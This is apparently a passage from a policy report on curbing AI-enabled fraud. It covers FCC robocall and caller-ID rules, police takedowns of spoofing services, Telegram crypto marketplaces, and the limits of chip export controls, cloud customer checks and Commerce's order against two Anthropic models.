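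The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone carriers, responded in February with a ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally requires callers to get the recipient's consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice. A robocall with a cloned voice can therefore be illegal whatever its message, and officials don't have to prove that it deceived anyone. The ruling adds little against fraudsters, who are already breaking other laws. It is less clear whether the ruling covers someone who speaks live through voice-changing software.

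The penalties in the Biden case depended more on the false phone number than on the fake voice. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the misleading caller ID, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

Lingo Telecom, the carrier that transmitted the calls, had given them the highest trust rating although the customer had no right to use the number displayed. The FCC first sought $2 million from Lingo and settled for $1 million, according to Neural IT's *Company to Pay $1M for AI Calls Mimicking Biden*. Lingo also accepted stricter compliance rules, Feiner reports in *Telecom will pay $1 million over deepfake Joe Biden robocall*. The FCC could identify everyone involved within weeks and penalise them directly because they were all in the United States, but scam calls from abroad require a different approach.

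### How carriers vouch for a call

The trust rating that Lingo misused belongs to a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which helps carriers detect false caller IDs. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, explains how it works:

1. The carrier that puts a call onto the network attaches a digitally signed record containing the carrier's name, the caller's number and a rating of A, B or C.
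2. An A means that the carrier knows the customer and vouches for the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C that it can vouch for neither.
3. The record normally travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can use the record when deciding whether to block or label the call.

The system only works on internet-based phone networks, and it can't detect a cloned voice. A fraudster who calls from a properly registered number can receive an A and then imitate anybody. The system helps against voice scams mainly because the signature identifies a carrier that investigators can question.

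In a traceback, investigators ask each carrier in turn where it got a suspicious call, until they reach the source or a carrier that won't answer. Carriers must commit to answering these requests within 24 hours.

### Refusing calls from foreign carriers

The FCC has little power over a carrier in another country, but it can tell American carriers whose calls to accept. A foreign call enters the country through a gateway provider, an American carrier that receives the call directly from a foreign one and passes it on. Since April 2023, American carriers may accept a foreign carrier's calls that display US numbers only if that carrier is in the Robocall Mitigation Database. To be listed, a carrier must identify itself, describe how it prevents illegal calls and promise to cooperate with investigations.

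The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) describes the effect of such rules on foreign carriers as "only indirect", because the legal duty falls on American companies. This gives the commission an advantage over regulators of nudify sites, because a foreign carrier has to register before it can send Americans calls from US numbers, whereas anyone can visit a foreign nudify site until somebody blocks it.

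The FCC can cut a carrier off by removing it from the database or by ordering its immediate partners to block it. It did both to the carrier Belthrough in March 2026. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) explains that the blocking order gave those partners 30 days. The removal gave all carriers only two business days to stop accepting calls directly from Belthrough. The FCC justified the removal by noting that Belthrough had certified under penalty of perjury that it would help with investigations, but then failed to do so.

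The FCC removes most carriers in batches. In December 2024 it told 2,411 carriers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. The FCC (2025) removed 185 of them on August 6, 2025, and over 1,200 more on August 25, so at least 57 percent of the warned carriers lost access within nine months. On September 2, 2026, the FCC (2026) removed another 14 companies that had not answered its orders or had not made meaningful corrections.

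These totals are a poor measure of how many scam calls the FCC stopped. Each of the first 185 carriers had appeared in at least one traceback as the source of a suspicious call, its gateway or a carrier that didn't respond. The FCC removed the second, much larger group for failing to keep accurate certifications, and some of those companies may have carried few illegal calls or none. The agency gave no estimate of how the number of scam calls changed after either removal.

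Carriers that have been cut off can also return under another name. Telecompetitor reports that the FCC moved towards blocking One Owl Telecom, an alleged gateway for foreign robocalls, after blocking One Owl's predecessor, One Eye. A removed carrier needs approval from two FCC bureaus to refile, but this only helps if staff recognise the people behind a new application in a database of over 11,000 filings.

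Some of those filings look doubtful. In July 2026, carriers stated in 6,689 of them that they had fully or partly adopted STIR/SHAKEN, but only 2,143 carriers were on the official list of companies authorised to use it. The gap does not prove that thousands of carriers lied, because related companies may be sharing one authorisation, but it does show that the FCC can't rely on a certification without checking it.

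The FCC also believes that some foreign carriers rent a server or a shared address in the United States to pass as American. This can spare them the scrutiny given to carriers from countries known for illegal calls. In May 2026 the commission proposed treating any carrier created or incorporated abroad as foreign, even if it has an American office. The definition would cover a foreign company that rents an American address, but not a new company that the same owner sets up in the United States.

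Carriers already have a duty to know who sends them traffic, but the current rule lets them decide which steps are reasonable. Another May proposal would require them to verify information about the companies that send them calls, monitor those companies and drop any that are likely sources of illegal calls. This resembles the position of an acquirer, which has to know its merchants because it is held responsible for them.

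### Why a cloned relative may still get through

Carrier rules suit mass robocalls better than calls from a fake relative. The existing duty to check other carriers concerns "a high volume of illegal traffic". Playing one recording to thousands of people creates an obvious pattern, but a fraudster who has cloned one person's voice may only need to call that person's parents, and that call may not stand out from ordinary traffic.

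Blocking particular numbers has a similar limit. Since February 2025 the FCC has required every carrier along a call's route, not just gateway providers as before, to block numbers on a reasonable do-not-originate list, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). These lists contain numbers that should never place calls, such as a bank's incoming-only line. They can stop a fraudster from displaying the bank's number, but a scammer posing as a grandson doesn't need to display a familiar number, because people in trouble often call from one their family doesn't know.

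A warning on the phone's screen might help more. Telecom Ramblings' *Beyond the Banners* describes an FCC proposal under which gateway providers would mark foreign calls, other carriers would pass the mark on, and the recipient's phone would show "Foreign Origin". A grandmother who believes her grandson is in a local police station would then have a reason to hang up and call him. Fraudsters could get around this by placing calls through an American carrier that doesn't know or care who they are, or by using an internet calling app, which bypasses the phone network.

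### iSpoof and its 59,000 accounts

Fraudsters often pay a specialised service to display a false number when they call. British police have closed two large ones, iSpoof and Russian Coms, and used the services' records to help find some of their customers.

iSpoof opened in December 2020. For a monthly subscription, users could make their calls appear to come from a bank and use other tools to obtain passwords and PINs. London's Metropolitan Police began investigating in June 2021 and infiltrated the site. American and Ukrainian authorities took its main website and server offline on November 8, 2022, two days after police had arrested its main administrator, Tejay Fletcher, in London.

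The server contained 70 million rows of data on 59,000 user accounts, according to The Record. Police also traced Bitcoin payments. They could not investigate everyone at once, so they began with users in Britain and people who had spent at least £100 in Bitcoin. The threshold was a sensible way to find regular users, though someone who paid for only one month could also have emptied several bank accounts. Police had arrested more than 100 people in Britain by the time they announced the operation.

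Fletcher pleaded guilty and received a sentence of 13 years and four months. According to CPS's *Man jailed for role in running website involved in multi-million-pound fraud* (2023), iSpoof paid out about £3.2 million in subscription income, at least £1.3 million of it to Fletcher, while victims worldwide lost an estimated £100 million or more. Users therefore paid about 3 pence for each pound they stole, so enforcement that only doubled the price would hardly have discouraged them.

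Closing iSpoof did not immediately stop all of its users. In July 2026 a court jailed the leader of a fraud group in Kent for three years and nine months. The Eastern Region Special Operations Unit reports on the police website ROCU that the group called more than 1,000 potential victims between June 2021 and December 2023. The calls continued for about 13 months after iSpoof went offline, apparently with other tools, and ended just before police arrested two of the group's members in January 2024.

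### Russian Coms and the phones that erased themselves

Russian Coms was run by people in London, despite its name, and had no link to Russia.

 

The operators of Russian Coms first sold a modified Android phone for £1,200 to £1,400 on a six-month contract. The phone displayed false numbers, hid the user's internet address and could wipe itself instantly. A later web version cost £350 a month and included a voice-changing feature, which the sellers claimed would match the caller's accent to the victim's location. They advertised on Snapchat, Instagram and Telegram, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Charged in "Russian Coms" Fraud Platform Case* (2026).

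Self-erasing phones did not protect the customers, because the operators' server also held data about them. Computer Weekly's *Police hunt scammers after takedown of Russian Coms fraud platform* (2024) reports that police compared 100,000 pieces of data, including names, phone numbers and internet addresses, with the public's fraud reports and other police databases. The comparison identified suspects and produced an initial list of 5,000 victims.

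People who reported a loss lost over £9,400 on average, so one successful call could pay for more than two years of the web service. Police estimated that users had stolen from 170,000 people in Britain. At that average, the total would be about £1.6 billion, but police put the losses in the tens of millions, so most of the 170,000 must have lost far less than the people who filed reports, or nothing.

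Police arrested two suspected developers in March 2024, and the service closed. Its operators warned customers on Telegram that "everything has been compromised" and that other providers had been too. An official at Britain's National Crime Agency said police were "breaking the trust that criminals have in online services". The warning may well have frightened some customers, but police have not published figures showing whether fraudulent calls fell.

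Prosecution has taken much longer than closure. In July 2026, the National Crime Agency (2026) announced charges against five people, 28 months after the first arrests. The charges include conspiracy to supply articles for use in fraud, and there appears to have been no verdict by early December.

Both services had suspected or confirmed operators in London, where British police could arrest them. The closures also benefited countries whose own police could not easily have reached the operators.

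Police could use this method against nudify sites too, because many keep email addresses, payment records and perhaps uploaded photos, which might help police identify victims. But a customer list helps prosecutors only where the customers' conduct is a crime, as bank fraud is almost everywhere.

### How a guarantee marketplace works

Scammers in Southeast Asia can buy much of what they need on "guarantee" marketplaces, which operate mainly through Telegram channels. Vendors offer stolen personal data, fake identity documents, money laundering, and software for changing a face or voice. The marketplace holds the buyer's payment until the vendor delivers, so criminals who have never met can do business. Payments are usually in USDT, a cryptocurrency that the company Tether issues and ties to the dollar.

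AI tools are a small part of the trade on criminal marketplaces. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis found that vendors of scam technology of all kinds received at least $375.9 million in cryptocurrency in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2026). The marketplaces handle billions of dollars, much of it for money laundering.

Chainalysis also reported a compound annual growth rate of 1,900 percent for AI vendors from 2021 to 2024. That would mean their income grew 20-fold each year, or 8,000-fold in three years. They must have started with almost no income, unless the figure is the total growth over the whole period. Either way, it is a poor guide to how large the AI trade is now.

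The largest marketplace was Huione Guarantee, which belonged to a Cambodian financial group and later renamed itself Haowang Guarantee. It had handled about $27 billion by the time Telegram closed its channels in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops*.

The US Treasury had proposed that month to cut the Huione Group off from the American financial system, and it made the rule final in October. This type of rule bars American banks from holding the accounts that a foreign institution uses to make dollar payments. It makes USDT harder to turn into money in a bank, because banks and exchanges that want American business have to be careful about Huione's money, but it doesn't directly stop two people from exchanging USDT.

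Huione apparently tried to get around the rule. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal to extend the rule to a company called H-Pay Service and to any successor. Covering successors in advance saves officials from writing a new rule after each name change, though a bank still has to recognise the successor. The FBI seized some of Huione's infrastructure on the day of the proposal.

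### From Huione to Tudou and Xinbi

Huione had prepared for a closure by buying 30 percent of a smaller marketplace, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024. After Telegram's ban, Huione directed merchants there. Other merchants went to Xinbi Guarantee, which Telegram had also banned but which soon recovered. The table combines figures from the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs with reports on each action.

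| Date | Action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Telegram bans Huione, Xinbi and others | Huione's volume falls by nearly 100%. Xinbi's daily inflows nearly double by late December |
| January 2026 | Tudou closes its Telegram groups | More of Xinbi's users move to SafeW, another messaging app |
| March 2026 | Britain sanctions Xinbi | Xinbi keeps operating and has about 658,000 Telegram subscribers by September |
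| September 2026 | The United States sanctions Xinbi and seizes its channels and $52.8 million | Xinbi appears to go offline |

Payments on a public blockchain are easier to follow than people who leave a deepfake site, so criminal crypto marketplaces provide some of the best evidence of displacement after a platform ban. But analysts disagree about how much business moved. TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) reports that Tudou's volume fell by about 74 percent before it shut down. Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* quotes a Wired report in which Elliptic, a competitor of TRM, said that Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month and that the trade had grown larger than ever after a brief drop.

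If Elliptic is right, the successors fully replaced Huione within months, but if Tudou shrank as much as TRM reports, Xinbi's growth may have replaced only part of what the other marketplaces lost. Each company decides for itself which cryptocurrency addresses belong to a marketplace, which probably explains some of their disagreement.

Some of Xinbi's growth would probably have happened without any ban, because the scam industry it serves was growing. The US government estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scams based in Southeast Asia in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2023. Still, the Treasury and TRM both report that criminals moved from Huione to Xinbi, and Xinbi offered similar services to many of the same customers.

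Estimates of Xinbi's size need similar care. The Treasury puts its total transactions since 2022 at over $24 billion and TRM at over $36 billion, but TRM counts only $17 billion in inflows. TRM's $36 billion figure probably includes money both entering and leaving the marketplace. TRM Labs' earlier report, *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume*, fits this explanation because it puts inflows at $8.9 billion, almost exactly half the total.

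### Taking away the replacements

After Telegram's first ban, Xinbi reduced its dependence on Telegram. In June 2025 it began moving merchants to SafeW, an encrypted messaging app from a company in Singapore, and promoting a wallet called XinbiPay or NewPay, which requires no identity check. One of the wallet's main addresses received $94.6 million in December 2025.

Because Telegram did not enforce a ban consistently, Xinbi had plenty of time to build up SafeW while continuing to find customers on Telegram. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, told The Hacker News in January 2026 that Telegram was "no longer taking any action" against these marketplaces. If Telegram had enforced a ban every week, Xinbi might have had to rely on SafeW before enough customers had installed it.

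TRM Labs' *UK Becomes First Country to Sanction Xinbi* (2026) notes that Britain's sanctions in March 2026 left out this backup system, covering neither SafeW nor NewPay. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026) shows that the American action in September covered the developers of both products as well as Xinbi itself, so app stores, hosts and other suppliers with American business now have a strong reason to drop them.

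*US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that a court also authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and that the government seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. That is only about 0.2 percent of the $24 billion Xinbi had processed, but most of that money had long since passed to vendors and launderers. A marketplace that loses the deposits it holds may also struggle to persuade customers to trust it with more.

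Infosecurity Magazine, citing Elliptic, reported that Xinbi appeared to be offline after the September action. Xinbi had also disappeared from Telegram in 2025 and come back, so a few days offline is weak evidence that it has closed for good. Its vendors also had alternatives. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026), published the following week, describes a group that advertised on both Xinbi and another marketplace, Dabai Guarantee. Vendors increasingly buy spare Telegram usernames and anonymous phone numbers, which help them open new accounts and avoid detection.

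A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security research institute, argues that governments should stop chasing individual marketplaces and concentrate on Telegram and Tether, on which they all rely. The case for targeting Tether is stronger. Xinbi found a substitute for Telegram and built its own wallet, but the wallet still handles USDT, Tether's stablecoin. Tether can freeze USDT at a particular address, wherever the owner lives and whichever app they use.

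Somebody has to identify the address before that power can be used, and criminals can move money to a new one in minutes. They could also switch to another cryptocurrency. But vendors and launderers want a currency that holds its value and is widely accepted, so agreeing on a replacement would be considerably harder than opening a new Telegram channel.

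## Computing power as a control point for large models

A nudify operator who loses one supplier of graphics processors can easily find another, because an image model runs on a single ordinary card. Large language models need much more memory and faster chips, which only a few companies design. Governments could therefore try to control frontier model services through the computing power those services need, an approach that is hardly possible with nudify sites. How well this would work depends on whether the operator has to train a model or only run one, and on how many people use the service.

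### Training a model and running one

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, while it processes trillions of words. Running a model means using the finished parameters to answer users. Each answer takes far less computing power than training did.

Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in July 2025, illustrates the difference between training a large model and running one. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Running at 40 percent of its top speed, a server with eight H200 accelerators (AI chips) from the American company Nvidia would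 need about 30 years to train Kimi K2, but it can run the finished model.

Somebody who wants to offer a dangerous model from abroad will therefore probably use an existing one rather than train their own. They could download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards with a little extra training, or get a stolen copy of a developer's model. Limits on large training runs can delay the creation of such a model, but they do little to stop people from running it afterwards.

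### What it costs to run a large model

A server has to keep all of a model's parameters in the memory of its accelerators, even if it uses only some of them for each token. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1,000 GB. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, which is enough to hold the model and leaves 128 GB for the conversations it is processing. If the operator compresses the parameters to half a byte each, which lowers quality somewhat, four H200s are enough.

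At an assumed $3 per accelerator-hour, renting the eight-accelerator server would cost about $210,000 a year (8 × $3 × 8,760 hours). At $5, it would cost $350,000. At the top of Indicator's estimate, an average nudify site takes in about twice the lower figure, so even a business of that size could afford one. The server would draw roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a few kitchen ovens, so its electricity use would hardly attract attention.

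The first version of Flux, one of the image models that nudify sites typically use, has about 12 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 12 GB, which fits on one good gaming graphics card. If that card rents for $1 an hour and makes a picture in ten seconds, it can produce 8,640 pictures a day and costs less than $9,000 a year.

Serving many people takes more than one copy of the language model. An estimate for a million daily users needs these assumptions:

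- A chatbot writes 5,000 tokens a day for each user, enough for ten fairly long answers.
- An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, writes 100,000 tokens a day for each user.
- At the busiest time of day, demand is three times the average.
- One server writes 3,000 tokens a second, shared among everyone using it.

| Service | Servers | Accelerators | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
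| One copy of the model, about 17,000 chatbot users | 1 | 8 | $210,000 |
| Chatbot with a million daily users | 58 | 464 | $12 million |
| Agents for a million daily users | about 1,160 | about 9,300 | $244 million |

Server speed is the least certain assumption. Good software could triple it, cutting the chatbot's needs to about 20 servers, while long conversations would lower it. Either way, the number of accelerators depends much more on what users do than on the size of the model. An operator who sells a dangerous model to a few hundred criminals needs one server, so a government would have to find eight chips among the millions in use.

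### Four ways to control chips

Governments can try to restrict who buys accelerators, who rents them, and where they go after the sale. The controls below are mostly American because American companies design most of the accelerators that large models run on.

| Control | Status in December 2026 | What the supplier can see | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | In force | The buyer's name and delivery address | Buyers of smuggled, resold or non-American chips |
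| Limits on remote access | In force since November 19 | The customer's headquarters and how much it rents | Small customers, and companies from countries the rule does not cover |
| KYC checks by cloud companies | No general American duty | Identity, payment, chips and hours | Customers of other clouds, and people who use front companies |
| Chip location checks | Apparently voluntary | Roughly where the chip is | Anyone using a chip in a permitted country |

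### Export licences and smuggled servers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, mainly to limit what Chinese companies can train and run.

The policy became less strict in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials assess licence applications for China. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse these applications, but they now consider those for chips up to about the level of the H200 case by case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump had announced that the US government would take a 25 percent fee on these sales. A Chinese company may therefore be able to buy the chip in the worked example legally.

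In November the agency tightened the rules for other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt.

Server trade between Malaysia and China shows why BIS was worried. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz treats the gap as a sign of smuggling. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a country, but a sixfold difference is hard to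 explain that way. At $400,000 per server, $3 billion would buy 7,500 servers.

Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, and its customs officers have stopped some shipments. At Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, they seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports a second seizure, in October, of servers declared as electric components. The shipment contained 30 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, so each was worth about $400,000. Together the two shipments were worth roughly US$25 million, less than 1 percent of the suspected smuggling in the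 previous two years.

Some of this trade is barely concealed. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it gets them from Malaysia. Some of these companies may be taking money for servers they don't have, but an operator in Russia who needs a single server still appears to have several possible suppliers.

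Enforcement also depends on how many staff BIS has and how it uses them. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS had added no companies to its export blacklist since October 2025. Export licences can make it difficult and expensive to collect 9,000 accelerators, because customs officers have a chance to catch each of the many shipments required. But someone who needs eight accelerators may only have to get one box past customs.

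### Renting chips in another country

A company that can't import chips can rent them in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes this as the gap officials wanted to close for Chinese AI companies. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on the subject, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. BIS acted through its own regulations, and said that the November rule should stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

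The rule still works through chip exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Those countries include China, Russia and Iran. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement also covers resales and later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. This is stricter than the BIS (2026) guidance of May 31, which let legitimate operators keep using the chips they had.

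BIS sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H200s, or 95 servers.

Ninety-five servers could train a model like Kimi K2 in about four months, so the limit suits a rule about training. It is much too high for a rule about running models, because the chatbot with a million daily users needs only 58 servers. The agent service would exceed the limit unless its operator spread the work over a dozen or more data centres. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres that share work as a single system, but separate copies of a model don't need to share anything.

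Most offshore operators would escape the rule for a simpler reason, which is where they are based. The rule does not cover a company headquartered in Belize or the Seychelles, however much computing power it rents, unless the exporter knows that it has a parent company in a listed country. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It is aimed mainly at Chinese companies and does not cover the places where nudify operators like to register their companies. An amendment listing more countries would be easy to draft, but it would affect many honest customers and encourage operators to register elsewhere.

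### What a cloud company knows about its customers

A cloud company has more control than a chip exporter because it can cut off a customer's access to computing power. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that governments use this control through a know-your-customer scheme for large amounts of computing power. Cloud companies would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which could tell the companies to refuse service. The threshold would be high, so the scheme wouldn't affect most customers.

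Heim and other colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They point out that a cloud company already knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long, and how much data goes in and out, without reading anything its customers store. It may be able to tell from this whether a customer is training a model or running one, since training keeps a large group of chips busy together for weeks, while the load on a public chatbot rises and falls with its users' day.

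This information is less useful for recognising a dangerous service. A company renting 58 servers to run a chatbot for criminals looks much like one renting 58 servers to run a homework helper. To distinguish them, the cloud company would have to ask which model the customer runs, who uses it and what safeguards it has, and then check the answers by using the service. That is feasible for a customer paying $12 million a year, but probably too expensive for every customer renting one server.

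American law does not generally require such checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who train large models that could help with malicious hacking. Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule by December 2026, and President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the training reports in January 2025. Even if the rule had taken effect, its reporting duty would not have covered a customer who only downloaded and ran a finished model.

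Some checks are a condition of buying chips. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* describes the January 2026 rule, under which applicants to sell H200-class chips to China must provide KYC checks and lists of remote users. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) advises data centres that the government expects them to investigate their customers in proportion to the risk. A data centre that follows this advice will mainly look for Chinese owners and military users, because the export rules focus on them.

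A determined operator can also get past an identity check by renting through a middleman like Funnull or using stolen accounts, as Storm-2139 did. Renting accelerators through a middleman should be harder than renting internet addresses, because someone has to pay $210,000 a year for each server. Operators could also choose a cloud company in a country that requires no checks. For KYC to be more than a nuisance, the rules would have to cover most countries with large data centres, including the resellers in them.

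### Checking where a chip is

A location check could help find smuggled accelerators. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several such computers can narrow the location to a region. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. To pretend that a chip is still in Malaysia, the smuggler would have to extract its secret signing key and use it on a machine there.

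Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to estimate where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would make location checks compulsory for chips that need an export licence, but no American rule in force appears to require them yet. A chip that stops responding may have been smuggled, or its owner may have disconnected it for security reasons. Unless the manufacturer can disable the chip, a missed check only gives BIS a reason to contact the last known buyer.

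Even a perfect location check shows only where the chip is, so an operator in the Seychelles could pass it by renting a server in a permitted country.

### How Commerce took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to AI models themselves. It sent the American AI company Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials can send such a letter without first writing a general rule, and had already done so for chips, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, including foreign customers in the United States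 and its own foreign employees.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order about foreigners, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, including Americans, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

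Commerce relaxed the order in stages. In late June, it let major American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It withdrew the controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

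The legal basis was weak. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. But people who use a hosted model see only its answers, while the parameters stay on the company's servers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that BIS has said potential access alone does not count as releasing technology. No court appears to have decided the question before Commerce withdrew the letter. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to.

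Ten days before the letter, an executive order had stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that the government had not published its framework by October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In November BIS formally abolished the export classification for AI model weights (the trained parameters), which the Biden administration had created in its last days. If officials want to withdraw another model quickly, they will probably have to send another letter.

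The episode shows how fast a state can act against a company at home. Commerce's letter got two models offline the same day, whereas San Francisco still had not served one of its nudify defendants after 18 months. Commerce could act this quickly because Anthropic has offices, staff, bank accounts and government customers in the United States, and because only Anthropic had the servers and parameters for those models. An operator in Russia who runs a downloaded model could ignore the same letter. Commerce could send letters to the operator's American suppliers, but it would first have to identify them.

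### Computing power buys less control each year

The calculation for a million users will soon be out of date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. A score of 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

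If the number of servers needed for a fixed level of ability fell at this rate, the agent service for a million users, which now needs about 1,160 servers, would need about 90 in a year, seven in two years and one within three years. It would be below BIS's limit after the first year.

The number of servers needed probably falls more slowly than estimated. Prices include profits, and Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge extra when they first reach a new level. Competition then lowers the price without reducing the number of chips needed. The price also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The estimate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on another. At 3.2-fold a year, it would take six years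 instead of three for the agent service to fit on one server.

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall in AI prices. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing, so most of the fall must come from better models and software, and from thinner margins. Customs officers can't stop better models and software at a border. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument using DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released highly competitive open-weight models despite the controls.

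As computing costs fall, open-weight models let more people run advanced AI on their own hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. If that still holds, anything the most advanced models could do in late 2025 will soon be possible on a gaming computer, and restricting computing power will then control those abilities no better than it controls nudification. Benchmarks may overstate what small models can do, since these models tend to know fewer facts and handle long tasks less well, so the delay could be longer for the abilities that matter most.

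The US government has considered acting against the models instead of the chips. Lawfare reports that the Trump administration was weighing export restrictions on the Chinese AI company Moonshot and an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Liability would give American cloud companies a strong reason to check what their customers run, but it would also hurt many businesses that use these models for harmless purposes. An operator abroad would lose access to American clouds but could run the same model elsewhere.

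### What still takes many chips

The newest models remain expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That figure covers serving customers as well as research, and no criminal business could afford a similar amount. Even Huawei, which has strong support from the Chinese state, is far behind in some respects. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. Chatham House accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power.

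Epoch AI adds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. An offshore operator of a large model therefore competes for chips with companies that can use them lawfully and at a profit. This competition keeps prices up and gives cloud companies little reason to take a suspicious customer. Nudify operators don't face this shortage, because they can use old or cheap cards that other buyers aren't competing for.

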